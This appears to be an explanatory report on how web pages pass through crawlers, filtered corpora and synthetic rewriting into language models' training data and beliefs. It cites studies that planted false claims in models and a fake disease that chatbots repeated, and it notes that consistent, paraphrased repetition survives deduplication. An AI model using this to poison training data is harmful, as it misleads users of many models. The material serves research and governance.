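# Pretraining corpus supply chains as a control point over what AI models believe

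## What a pretraining corpus is and how its text becomes a model's beliefs

A pretraining corpus is the body of text on which a developer first trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It often runs to trillions of tokens, the units of text a model processes, which average about three quarters of an English word. Most of the text comes from the public web. Developers write little of it, and many don't collect it either. Newspapers, hobbyists, governments and companies publish the pages, programs called crawlers visit and copy them, and other groups filter the copies and release them as ready-made training sets. A model learns most of its factual claims from this material, so anyone who can add text to it, withhold text from it or sort it has some influence over the claims the model later produces.

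### From a sentence to a trained model

During training, the model learns to predict each token in the corpus from the text before it. For the sentence "Most cakes bake at 350°F," the model receives "Most cakes bake at" and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make "350" slightly more probable after words like these. This lowers −log P(next token | preceding text), added up over the whole corpus. The formula has no term for whether the text is true, so a page that gave 450°F would push the parameters towards "450" in the same way.

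Prediction on this scale takes more than copying. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that a model needs some grasp of how to multiply to continue the worked solution to 347 × 28. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describe the base model this first stage produces as a very good predictor of its corpus.

The Allen Institute for AI released the data for every training stage of its Olmo 3 models, which makes it possible to see the whole process, a rare opportunity. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens. About 76% of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and nearly 14% from academic PDFs. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply 0.04%. Pretraining uses over 90% of the computing power and gives the model its broad knowledge of language,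 facts, and the styles and opinions of many writers.

Mid-training continues the same prediction exercise on a smaller, more selected mix, heavy in mathematics, code and questions with answers. For Olmo 3 this meant 100 billion tokens, followed by another 50 or 100 billion of long documents. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists better data and the ability to handle longer texts among the stage's main contributions. The stage matters to questions of influence because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately save small, valuable sources for it that would be too small to make a difference in the main mix. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. The stage's size therefore varies between models. *Operationalising the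 Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 3.2 trillion mid-training tokens against 8 trillion of pretraining for the open model SmolLM3, a far larger share than Olmo 3's.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers feed it dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust its parameters to make the replies they prefer more likely. In the same comparison, post-training for the Olmo 3 family used 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining figure. This stage teaches the model manners, obedience to instructions and habits of reasoning. It is less clear how much it changes the model's beliefs. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly selects and refines one character, "the Assistant", from the many that the base model learned to imitate.

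### What counts as a belief, and how to measure one

A model's belief here means a claim that the model asserts or favours consistently across wordings and contexts. A one-off answer that a slightly different question would have reversed does not count. Calling such a claim a belief implies nothing about inner experience.

The simplest test is a direct question. Base models are not trained to answer questions, so researchers often rewrite the question as an unfinished sentence. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025), for instance, turned a question about which network airs a television show into a statement that stops where the network's name belongs.

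A single answer is weak evidence, so the next step is to reword the question. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, put each of their two-option questions to a model in eight formats, using four phrasings, each with the options in both orders. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, went further. They trained models on false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, and then set tasks in which the claim mattered but did not appear, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also pressed the models to reconsider, in one test through four rounds of debate with another model. Finally, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity.

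These tests can disagree. One model in the study had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law (the real law is an inverse square). It used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as an error when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that contained it. There is no clear yes or no answer to whether the model "believed" the law, and a study that reports only one kind of test may overstate its findings.

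A third method skips the answer and reads off probabilities. The researcher compares how likely the model makes a true completion and a false one. This looks neutral, but Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, shows that it can mislead badly. Suppose half the pages in a corpus give 350°F and the other half scatter evenly over ten wrong temperatures. A model that merely reproduces these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%. Set against any single rival the truth wins easily, although the model has no preference for truth at all. Krestnikov's remedy is to count every wrong completion together:

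share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(false₁) + P(false₂) + … ]

In the cake example the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or one half, which is correct. The two measures differed widely in Krestnikov's experiment, where a small model favoured correct solutions 87% of the time on the usual pairwise test, but those solutions had 59% of the total probability.

### Repetition and consistency

A model learns a claim most reliably when it appears often in the corpus. Testing this requires counting how often each fact occurs, which string searches do poorly because a name like "Buffalo" may mean a city, an animal or a football team. Gottesman and colleagues therefore labelled every mention of a person, place or thing in English Wikipedia and trained twelve small models on it. The best predictor of a correct answer was the number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer, ahead of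 the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page. The models answered about 7% of all test questions correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often shared a passage. Larger models did better on common facts but hardly any better on rare ones.

How often a fact appears only partly explains whether a model learns it. The same models learned some facts from fewer than a dozen passages and forgot others that had appeared more than a thousand times. Using names seems to help, since the models did better on the most common facts when the text used names than when it relied on "he" or "the team".

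The consistency of false text also matters. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment (86 million parameters, tiny by current standards) gave the correct solutions a 59% share. When every error followed one consistent false rule, that share stayed just under 50% at every model size. This suggests that random errors partly cancel out, while consistent ones do not. However, correct solutions did gain some advantage over one other consistent false rule, and Krestnikov has no explanation for it. The results may also not carry over from school mathematics to news or history. They are still relevant to deliberate influence, because a campaign that repeats one claim is much more like a consistent rule than random error. Experiments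 on larger models have addressed how many documents it takes to change a belief.

Models can also learn which sources to favour. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, trained GPT-3 on descriptions from two invented news outlets that contradicted each other. Other training text agreed with one outlet 75% of the time. On new cases, the model's answers matched that outlet's descriptions 92% of the time. So whether a model adopts a false claim can depend on how often other training text agrees with the claim's source, as well as on how many true statements contradict the claim.

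### Descriptions that turn into behaviour

In the main experiment in *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. The training text contained no examples of Pangolin answering in German, but when the researchers asked the model to respond as Pangolin to an English question, it could reply in German. They call this out-of-context reasoning, in which the model uses a statement from its training that does not appear in the prompt.

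The effect depended on varying the wording of each description. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the model did no better than chance variation would explain. With 300 paraphrases, it performed the right task 17% of the time, against 2% for an untrained baseline. Recalling a description was also much easier than acting on it, especially for small models.

Seventeen percent is modest, and the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary pretraining because it added its text to a finished base model. Tice and colleagues came closer to ordinary pretraining by training models from scratch with different amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. The text changed which actions the models chose in the role of an AI assistant, and post-training weakened the effect without removing it. Marks and colleagues suggest that the text has this effect because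 the base model treats statements about AI assistants as evidence about the character it will have to play.

The form of the text also matters. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used mid-training documents to tie harmful behaviour to a special marker, aiming to keep the behaviour out of normal use. Documents that showed the behaviour worked better than documents that only described it, though descriptions alone had some effect. A corpus can therefore shape how a model behaves as well as what it states as fact, and the people who wrote the relevant pages may not have intended this.

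### Learned in training or looked up

Many assistants now search the web while they answer, so a false claim can reach a user through the model's training data or through search results. People often confuse these two routes.

Suppose someone asks an assistant how hot the oven should be, and it wrongly answers 450°F. The error may have come from retrieval, if the assistant ran a search and repeated a mistake from a recipe page. Once the site corrects the page, or the search tool stops returning it, the next user gets a better answer. Or the error may have come from training, if the model learned the claim from many pages and answered without searching. Correcting those pages now won't change the model, because its parameters already reflect them. The developer has to train it further, or clean the corpus and train a new model, and so does every other developer who used the same corpus.

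Slocum and colleagues compared two ways of giving a model false claims. One put the claims in the model's instructions, which resembles retrieval in that the text is present when the model answers. The other, closer to pretraining, trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting each claim. Both methods led models to use the claim in practical tasks. When challenged, the instructed models often gave it up, while the trained models mostly defended it unless it flatly contradicted basic knowledge.

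Retrieval has weaknesses of its own. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models conflicting passages and found that they favored governments and newspapers over individuals and social media, but not when the less credible sources repeated their claims. What a model has already learned also affects how it uses the text it is given. Gottesman and colleagues gave their models sentences such as "The capital of France is Rome" and found that strongly learned associations were the hardest to override. In a similar test, *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that only 17 of 31 models were more likely to answer from memory about frequently mentioned countries. The largest model was not among them.

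Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell from a chatbot's answer alone whether the model trained on a claim or looked it up. In early 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg invented an eye-related skin condition, "bixonimania". The team published two blog posts and two sham papers about it, and chatbots went on to present it as real, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* reports that both papers have since come down. Their removal stops a search tool from fetching them at their old address, but it would not affect a model that had already trained on them.

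### The chain, and who decides at each link

Between a writer and a model's belief lie several decisions, usually by people who have never met.

| Link | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Anyone who publishes, from a Wikipedia editor to a state news agency | What the text claims, and how often |
| Host site | The site's owner | Whether the page stays up and whether crawlers may copy it |
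| Crawler | The crawl's operator | Which pages to fetch, and how often to return |
| Derived corpus | The team that filters a crawl and releases the result | Which fetched pages become training text |
| Developer's mix | The model's developer | Which corpora to use, in what proportions, and what to add or rewrite |
| Model | The same developer | How mid-training and post-training build on what the model has learned |

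Real chains can be shorter. The Allen Institute handled two links itself by running its own crawler for the academic PDFs in Olmo 3. Yet many chains pass through the same few points. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) name nine well-known corpora built on Common Crawl, and trace the web text behind GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM to it as well. All three researchers work for the foundation that runs the crawl, so they have some interest in presenting it as important, but their main point, that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched, is hard to dispute.

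Derived corpora further concentrate decisions about what text models learn from. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, states that roughly 70% of them came from Nvidia's public Nemotron datasets. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a smaller model whose developers combined four public sources and added only three filters, one of which removes empty documents. Other people had already selected most of the text that model was trained on. Both developers publish their data recipes, but many others do not, so these examples cannot show how common such dependence is across the industry.

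The power of a link in the supply chain depends on how many models use text that passes through it and how much one decision there changes each model. A lone author can in principle reach every model but will rarely change one by much. A developer can change its own model thoroughly but doesn't affect its competitors' models. Crawl operators and the makers of derived corpora reach many models, but they sort text in bulk and may have little control over any particular claim. The case for governing the corpus depends on which of these links, if any, lets one actor change what many models assert.

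## How a page becomes training text: the evidence of crawl records and released code

Common Crawl publishes statistics on every crawl, and a few developers release the code and document counts behind their training sets. Researchers can use these records to follow a web page almost all the way into a model's training mix and see where someone made a choice.

### Common Crawl

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007, after leaving Google. Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024) traces the idea to Elbaz's worry that Google's huge store of data would make it a "monopoly of innovation". Elbaz wanted to give researchers and small companies the same raw material, and for most of the archive's history researchers were its main users. Then, in 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3, which got more than 80% of its training tokens from Common Crawl, a nonprofit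 that had one employee around that time.

Many models depend on Common Crawl, a small organisation. It now has about 18 people, according to its *About* page, and its main funder is still the Elbaz Family Foundation. Amazon hosts the archive, which exceeds 10 petabytes, under a sponsorship programme, and anyone can download it for free.

Common Crawl releases a new crawl about once a month. For the latest, its crawler, CCBot, fetched 2.20 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains between 6 and 19 November, according to *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). That is an average of 64 pages per domain, though well-linked sites get many more. Of the URLs, 767.9 million (35%) were new to the archive, and the crawler had fetched the rest at least once before. *September 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that only 27% of the URLs were new in a crawl of nearly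 the same size, so both crawls mostly revisited known pages.

Common Crawl's staff have told Baack and others that the archive is not a copy of the web. Its crawler, CCBot, collects HTML pages and rarely PDFs or images. It samples each site, so a single crawl contains some Wikipedia articles but never all of them. Since March 2025 it has truncated files at 5 MiB (previously 1 MiB), and it does not crawl sites that disallow it.

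### How the crawler chooses pages

No crawler can fetch everything, so Common Crawl needs a rule for what to fetch first. Since 2017 it has relied mainly on harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate a site from the rest of the web. For a site x, the score adds up the inverse of the distance from every other site y:

H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x)

Here d(y, x) is the smallest number of links needed to get from y to x. A site that links to x directly adds 1, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no route to x adds nothing.

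In a web of four sites, a newspaper links to an encyclopedia, a blog links to both, and a new site links to the blog. No site links to the new site. The encyclopedia scores 2.5, with 1 from the newspaper, 1 from the blog, and 1/2 from the new site, which reaches it through the blog. The newspaper scores 1.5, the blog 1, and the new site 0. If the blog linked to the new site, the new site's score would rise to 1. If the newspaper linked to it instead, its score would rise to 1.5, because the blog's readers could get there through the newspaper.

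Common Crawl's own descriptions are not entirely consistent about whether a domain's score depends on incoming or outgoing links. In a January post on how site owners use its data, Common Crawl (2026) calls a domain central if it can reach many others in few hops, which would count outgoing links. Baack, who interviewed the main crawl engineer, describes incoming links, as in the formula above. If outgoing links counted, the encyclopedia would score 0, the new site would tie for first place, and anyone could improve their own score by adding links to their own pages. Common Crawl very probably counts incoming links, since it advises site owners in the same January post to seek links from well-connected sites.

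Each page inherits the score of its domain. Common Crawl keeps a database of known URLs, which held 25 billion entries in August 2023. Before each crawl, it adjusts the scores to favour URLs that are new or that it has not fetched recently, then fills a monthly quota with no fixed minimum score. Paris and colleagues add that the operator also sets host budgets, which limit how much the crawler takes from one host, and cutoffs for deleting URLs.

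A new article on an established newspaper's site does very well under these rules because it gets both the newspaper's score and the bonus for being new, while the same article on a new site gets only the bonus.

The size of the quota is partly a judgement about quality. Common Crawl's director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would reach lower-ranked pages and bring in more junk. Staff also intervene by hand against spam, such as networks of junk domains that link to one another and trap the crawler. Otherwise they avoid judging content. The director thought that people who want to change what a model does should act "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion".

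The selection rule favours sites that other sites already link to, even though it does not judge content. The crawler also runs from the United States, so multilingual sites tend to serve it their English pages. Baack (2024) reported that most of the archive was in English. The share in a recent crawl was about 41%, according to *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (Burns, 2026). Many of the details about selection come from two interviews in 2023 and may be out of date, although the *About* page confirms that the crawler still uses harmonic centrality to set priorities, alongside PageRank, Google's original measure of a page's importance.

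### A persistent core and a changing shell

Paris and colleagues, the Common Crawl researchers from the previous section, tried to measure how much these rules favour established sites in practice, using the crawl statistics for 2020 to 2025.

In an urn model of the crawl, the balls are the domains that the crawler can choose from. Each crawl draws a fraction c of them, called its coverage. Between crawls, a fraction α of the domains stays in the urn and new domains replace the rest. If all domains were alike, the share of one crawl's domains that reappear t crawls later would be c × αᵗ, which shrinks towards zero as t grows.

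The data did not fit. The researchers estimated c and α once from the overlap between pairs of crawls, and again from how fast the total number of distinct domains grew over successive crawls. The two estimates disagreed, which suggested that the urn held more than one kind of domain. They therefore added a core, a fraction κ of the urn that never disappears and that the crawler never misses, and let c and α describe only the remaining "shell":

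overlap after t crawls = κ + (1 − κ) × c × αᵗ

With this change, both kinds of data gave a core of about 0.4. Coverage came out at about 0.78. On these figures the core makes up some 46% of the domains in any one crawl, more than its share of the urn, because the crawler draws all of the core and only part of the shell. (Strictly, the formula should use that larger share as its floor, so the 0.4 is approximate.)

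Paris and colleagues give a shell survival rate for the German Academic Web but not for Common Crawl. The German Academic Web is a separate archive that starts from about 150 German academic homepages and counts individual pages instead of domains. Its core was only 0.06, with survival (α) of 0.62 and coverage of 0.51. A page outside the core therefore lasts α / (1 − α), or about 1.6 crawls on average, and the crawler misses it about half the time. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris and Paris, 2026) had used the simpler model to estimate the same archive's coverage at 46%, so the two estimates are at least in the same range.

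Every crawl includes some pages from an established site in the core, and a developer who uses many crawls may find in one a page that another missed. A site in the shell has about a 22% chance of being left out of any one crawl and a 5% chance of being left out of two in a row, if it stays in the urn.

That probably overstates a new site's chances. The urn contains only domains that the crawler already considers eligible. Common Crawl's monthly maps of links between sites cover between 94 and 163 million domains, while the November crawl took pages from 34.2 million. A domain also counts as covered if the crawler fetches a single page from it. And the shell is uneven, since the two estimates of its coverage still disagreed after the researchers added the core. They think some shell domains behave almost like the core while others come and go quickly, and a new site with few links is likely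 to be in the second group.

### What site owners do with this

Common Crawl helps people who want their sites in training data. In June 2026 it published *The AI Visibility Audit*, a free guide for specialists in search-engine optimisation, which means getting pages to rank well in search results. Burns, the nonprofit's web intelligence lead, wrote the guide and says the audit takes about 90 minutes with free tools.

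*How to Run an AI Visibility Audit*, an article by a consultant in the trade, describes five checks for a site owner to make. The first three are whether CCBot can reach the site, which of the site's pages are in Common Crawl's index, and how central its domain is. The fourth covers structured data, the machine-readable labels that identify a business, its products and its authors. The fifth is whether the main text is in the page's raw HTML. This matters because CCBot never runs JavaScript, as Search Engine Journal notes, so it misses text that a script loads later.

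Many sites fail the first check without their owners knowing. According to Search Engine Journal, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, blocks AI crawlers on any domain created there since July 2025 unless the owner changes the setting. This default is also a control point, and it applies before Common Crawl's rules do.

According to the January post, site owners also use the centrality scores to compare their own domain with competitors', track it over time and decide where to seek links. Metehan Yesilyurt, a search consultant, built a free tool for this that covers about 18 million domains. Yesilyurt's article suggests that a local business seek mentions from local newspapers, universities and chambers of commerce. Common Crawl encourages this interest and has warned owners that a lower-priority site "might not make it into the next training run".

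There is little evidence that any of this affects model outputs. The January post argues that central sites are visited more often, so they appear in more monthly archives and therefore have a greater presence in training data. The last step is doubtful because developers usually remove duplicates, so ten captures of the same page may well count as one. Centrality helps a site more by getting more of its pages into the archive.

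The post also notes that the highest-ranked domains, including Facebook, Google, YouTube and Wikipedia, are among those that chatbots cite most. But Baack reports that Facebook has blocked Common Crawl for years, so inclusion in the archive cannot explain why chatbots cite Facebook. According to the post, the most likely explanation for the overlap is that these domains are genuinely authoritative.

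### From the crawl to a training mix: Dolma 3

Developers discard most of the archive when they build a training corpus. Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus for Olmo 3, is among the best-documented examples. Ettinger and colleagues started with 104 Common Crawl releases, up to December 2024, which held 252.6 billion documents. The final mix contains 3.15 billion of them, or about one in eighty.

An extraction program strips each page of its menus, scripts and formatting and keeps the text. For many of the crawls, the team reused text already extracted for DCLM, a separate corpus and benchmark for comparing ways of filtering Common Crawl.

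The next programs drop pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, and pages that are very short, very long, repetitive, or full of symbols or common spam phrases. A small classifier then identifies the language of each page, and the pipeline keeps only English. These steps remove 84.6% of the documents and leave 38.8 billion. None of the rules checks whether a page is accurate, so a false page passes as easily as a true one if both are well formatted, and a useful page made up mainly of numbers may be removed.

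**Deduplication.** The team then removed exact copies, which made up 67% of what was left. A second program removed near-copies, such as the same article on several sites with different headers and footers. It found these by comparing short stretches of text, and kept the copy with the latest crawl date from each group. A third program cut long passages that recurred across documents, keeping at least one occurrence of each. These steps left 9.7 billion documents.

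Deduplication strongly affects who can gain influence through repetition. If a hundred newspapers reprint the same agency report word for word, the corpus will contain it roughly once, but if they each rewrite it, all hundred versions may survive. In Berglund and colleagues' experiments, paraphrases taught a model more than identical copies did, so deduplication removes the easiest kind of repetition but leaves the kind that seems to work better.

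One classifier sorts the pages into 24 topics, such as politics or science and technology. Another, trained on examples of good and bad text, scores each page for quality. The good examples came from OpenHermes-2.5, UltraChat and WildChat, which consist largely of instructions and conversations in which chatbots wrote the answers, and from ELI5, which comes from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The bad examples were ordinary web pages. A page therefore scores well if it reads like a helpful answer to a question. A reliable page in another style, such as a court judgment or the minutes of a meeting, may score worse than a fluent explanation that contains mistakes.

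Finally, the team decided how much of each topic and source to use. They trained many very small models, of 30 million parameters each, on different mixtures, tested them on benchmarks, and used the results to predict which mixture would do best. They also repeated the best-scoring pages within each topic. In one of their examples, the pipeline discards the bottom 40% of pages and uses the top 5% seven times each.

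The table compares the tokens available from each source with the tokens in the final mix.

| Source | Available | In the mix | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Web pages about mathematics | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Scientific papers in LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
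| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

Mathematical web pages appear at more than four times their natural amount, while a third of the Wikipedia text goes unused. The Wikipedia copy dates from March 2023, almost two years before the last of the crawls. Among ordinary web pages too, the chosen mixture strongly favours science, mathematics and software. This emphasis resulted from the benchmarks Ettinger and colleagues chose, not from a decision that these subjects deserved more attention than, say, history. When they tried other sets of benchmarks, focused on questions and answers, mathematics or code, each produced a different mixture. Choosing benchmarks is therefore an editorial decision about what a model is trained on, though developers rarely discuss it as one.

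The Allen Institute collected the academic PDFs with its own crawler, which started from academic sites and paper repositories and gathered 238 million files. Filters for language, spam, duplicates, personal information and layout reduced them to 108 million. Academic authors therefore have a route into Olmo 3 that does not depend on Common Crawl.

### Other definitions of quality

Other corpora make different choices at the same steps and so favour different sources. Google built C4 in 2019 from a single Common Crawl snapshot. To exclude pornography, it removed every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene terms, but Baack notes that this also removed harmless pages from LGBTQIA+ communities. For Pile-CC, the research group EleutherAI trained its classifier to prefer text that resembled pages Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times. The tastes of Reddit's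 fairly uniform membership therefore had some influence on every model that used the corpus.

FineWeb, which Hugging Face released in 2024, is another filtered version of Common Crawl. A subset called FineWeb-Edu keeps only documents that seem to have high educational value. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) cites reports that training on this subset substantially improves model performance in science and mathematics, which helps explain its popularity. Such a filter would presumably be more likely to keep a page explaining vaccines than a patient's diary.

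Developers often filter text in less common languages less strictly. The developers of LLM-jp-4, a Japanese model, collected Japanese text as broadly as possible and prioritized size. Strict filtering requires plenty of text, so one site in a smaller language is likely to have more influence on a model's training text in that language than a comparable English site has on its English text.

Some large corpora start from sources other than a general crawl. Common Corpus contains 2 trillion tokens that are free of copyright or under permissive licences, according to *Under the Influence* (2026), and the Common Pile is a similar collection of openly licensed text. This approach gives more weight to text from public institutions and from anyone who gives their work away. It also changes the style of the text. In the samples that *Under the Influence* used, sentences from Common Corpus averaged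 38.7 tokens, against 24.3 for Wikipedia. Small models trained on Common Corpus perform about as well as others of their size, but the largest open models now use well over 2 trillion tokens.

### When a model rewrites the page

The steps so far select text or delete parts of it. More recently, developers have also begun using language models to rewrite web pages before training, because good text is scarce. Strict filters leave too little for a long training run, and repeating the same pages brings less and less benefit after about four passes.

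*Nemotron-CC* (2024) describes an Nvidia corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 4.4 trillion are original web text and a model generated the other 1.9 trillion, or 30%. *Recycling the Web* (2025) proposes a method called ReWire, in which a model writes improved versions of middling-quality pages that a filter like DCLM's would reject. A filter then selects the best of these, and the developers add them to DCLM's original pages. Models trained on the combination did better on DCLM's benchmark.

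In Olmo 3, rewriting is concentrated in mid-training. About 58% of the tokens at that stage come from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label as synthetic. Some of these sources contain math or code exercises, but others contain factual text in a new form, including 5.9 billion tokens of question-and-answer "flashcards" from Reddit and 3 billion tokens of reading-comprehension questions based on Wikipedia.

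Rewriting gives more power to whoever picks the rewriting model and writes its instructions. That model can drop a qualification, correct an error, introduce one, or state a tentative claim more firmly, and do so in the same way across billions of pages. Such errors would be consistent, like Krestnikov's false rule, and so less likely to cancel out. None of these three sources measures how often rewriting changes what a page claims. Rewriting can also let in a badly written page that a quality classifier would have excluded, because the model improves the page's style while leaving its claims more or less intact.

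### How far developers depend on the same corpora

The most frequently cited figure on the use of Common Crawl in training comes from the Mozilla Foundation, where Baack works. Of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023, at least 64% trained on some filtered version of Common Crawl. Developers used it partly out of habit. The BigScience project, which built an open multilingual model, included a filtered version because leaving it out would have made comparisons with earlier models less valid. The figure is now dated, since it covers no model from the last three years.

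Newer disclosures suggest that open developers still rely on shared text, but increasingly take it from a few other developers who have already filtered it. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes the data for Marin, a project that develops models in public. Marin's latest large run began with 152 open datasets, containing 25.25 trillion tokens in 18.71 billion documents. Held notes that most of the volume comes from a handful of labs.

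The Marin team also searched all 152 datasets for duplicates, which made up only 12% of the documents and 8% of the tokens. These low figures don't show that the datasets come from different websites, because most of the datasets had presumably been deduplicated before, and a search for copies misses rewritten versions of the same page.

Nvidia is the clearest example of a lab that supplies training data to others, and Motif 3 is not its only large user. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models that uses Nvidia's Nemotron datasets for web text, code, mathematics and instructions. The developers took French text from RedPajama, another public corpus built on Common Crawl, and Hindi text from several more, including FineWeb2, C4 and CulturaX. Some of the text in other languages was machine-translated from questions and answers that a model had written from English web pages. A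 speaker of one of those languages may therefore get an answer that came from an English page and was changed by two automatic steps.

For open models, a decision at Nvidia about what counts as high quality can now affect more of the training text than most decisions by the models' own developers. Common Crawl is further upstream and hosts copies of both DCLM and Nemotron-CC, but it mostly decides which sites to visit. The makers of derived corpora decide which pages to keep, how often to repeat them and, increasingly, how to reword them. Nobody seems to have repeated Mozilla's count for the models of 2025 and 2026.

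### What closed developers use

The companies behind the most widely used chatbots depend less on shared corpora. Baack reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all had their own crawlers by 2024. Anthropic also has one, ClaudeBot. A company with its own crawler can decide which sites it visits and how often, and it doesn't have to publish those rules.

Closed developers also have text that no public crawl contains. OpenAI has licensed content from news publishers, including the Associated Press and News Corp. In a 2025 copyright ruling, a US judge described how Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books. Since 2025, Anthropic has also trained on conversations from consumer accounts where users allow it. A developer with a strong model can also produce synthetic text on a large scale, as Nvidia has done publicly.

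No one can tell from public records how much each of these contributes. Baack found that leading companies had stopped describing their pretraining data, and gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 as examples. Researchers cannot check which crawls such a company used, what its filters rejected, how often it repeated a source or whether a model rewrote the text first. Dolma 3 is a useful guide to the kinds of decisions involved, but its numbers may be far from those of a commercial model.

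This also limits what a search of Common Crawl's index can establish. If a page is in the index, a closed developer could have trained on it, but may have filtered it out. If the page is missing, the developer may still have it from its own crawler or under a licence. Burns's warning to site owners, "If you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model," is close to true of an open model built entirely on Common Crawl. For ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, nobody outside the companies can confirm it, and it is probably false for many sites.

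## Provenance and versioning: what can be traced from a page to a model

Finding a page in Common Crawl's index shows only that a developer could have trained on it. To learn more, someone has to follow the page through each later step, which is possible only if the people at each step kept records.

Common Crawl keeps good records of the pages it fetches. For each page, it records the URL, the time of capture to the second, and a digest, a short string computed from the page's contents that changes if even one character does. The record also gives the archive file and the capture's position within it, so anyone can download that exact copy. Common Crawl's *CDXJ Index*, a guide to these records, shows two captures of one page, from 14 and 16 October 2025, with different digests. The text may not have changed between them, because the digest covers the raw HTML, and a new menu would also change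 it.

Each Common Crawl snapshot has its own index and a name that gives the year and week, such as CC-MAIN-2025-13. No index covers all snapshots, so tracing a page's history takes a separate query for each one.

Some derived corpora pass this information on. Each document in Hugging Face's FineWeb carries its URL, capture date, snapshot name, archive file and original record identifier, according to the corpus's documentation page. The page also lists the changes between versions. Version 1.1.0 replaced 11 snapshots because of a deduplication bug, and version 1.3.0 added about 400 billion tokens that an earlier error had left out. A developer who reports training on FineWeb without giving a version therefore hasn't fully identified the training data.

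The last record is the mixing recipe, which lists how much of each corpus went into the model and how often it was repeated. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) uses the published recipe for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, to trace the model's web text through three stages. It began as DCLM-Pool, the raw text of Common Crawl pages. Simple rules and deduplication reduced this to DCLM-RefinedWeb, and a quality classifier then picked the top 10%.

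### Where the trail breaks

Details about a page are first lost when its text is extracted. Common Crawl offers extracted text with little more than a URL and a date attached. Extraction also removes formatting, so a sentence that the site has crossed out may look like any other. Common Crawl notes that its indexes from before November 2019 don't flag pages that the crawler cut short. If the crawler missed a correction notice at the bottom of a long page, those indexes may not show that anything is missing.

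Deduplication loses more provenance information. When a pipeline keeps one copy of an article that a hundred sites carried, the corpus lists only one site as the source, which may not be the original publisher. Rewriting is worse, because the new text never existed on the web and has no capture record. A developer can note which page the text came from, but the page's digest no longer matches anything in the corpus, and a false claim may have come from the rewriting model rather than the page.

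For most commercial models, a page can be traced only as far as the training mix, which the developer keeps secret. The model's name may not identify a fixed version either. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), a study of outdated search results, lists exact revisions for the Llama and Qwen models it tested but labels some hosted models "floating" because their providers give no revision.

### A correction made in March

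Suppose a recipe site has listed 450°F as the baking temperature for most cakes since the start of 2021, and the owner corrects this to 350°F on 20 March 2025. Suppose also that the crawler captures the page for every snapshot and that the page passes every filter.

Every snapshot up to February 2025 contains the false figure and always will, because Common Crawl does not edit its archive files after publication. The March snapshot could contain either figure, depending on which day the crawler visited the page. Snapshots from April onwards contain the correct figure.

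How a derived corpus inherits the error depends on when its data ends and how copies are handled. DCLM-Pool ends in December 2022 (*TiC-LM*, 2025). *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) runs to September 2024, with exact copies removed across all snapshots but near-copies removed only within each one.

| Corpus | Latest crawl | Copies kept | Figure on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
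| DCLM-Pool | December 2022 | All | 450°F |
| Essential-Web | September 2024 | One of each exact text | 450°F |
| Dolma 3 | December 2024 | The latest | 450°F |
| FineWeb 1.3.0 | December 2024 | One per snapshot | 450°F, up to 30 times |
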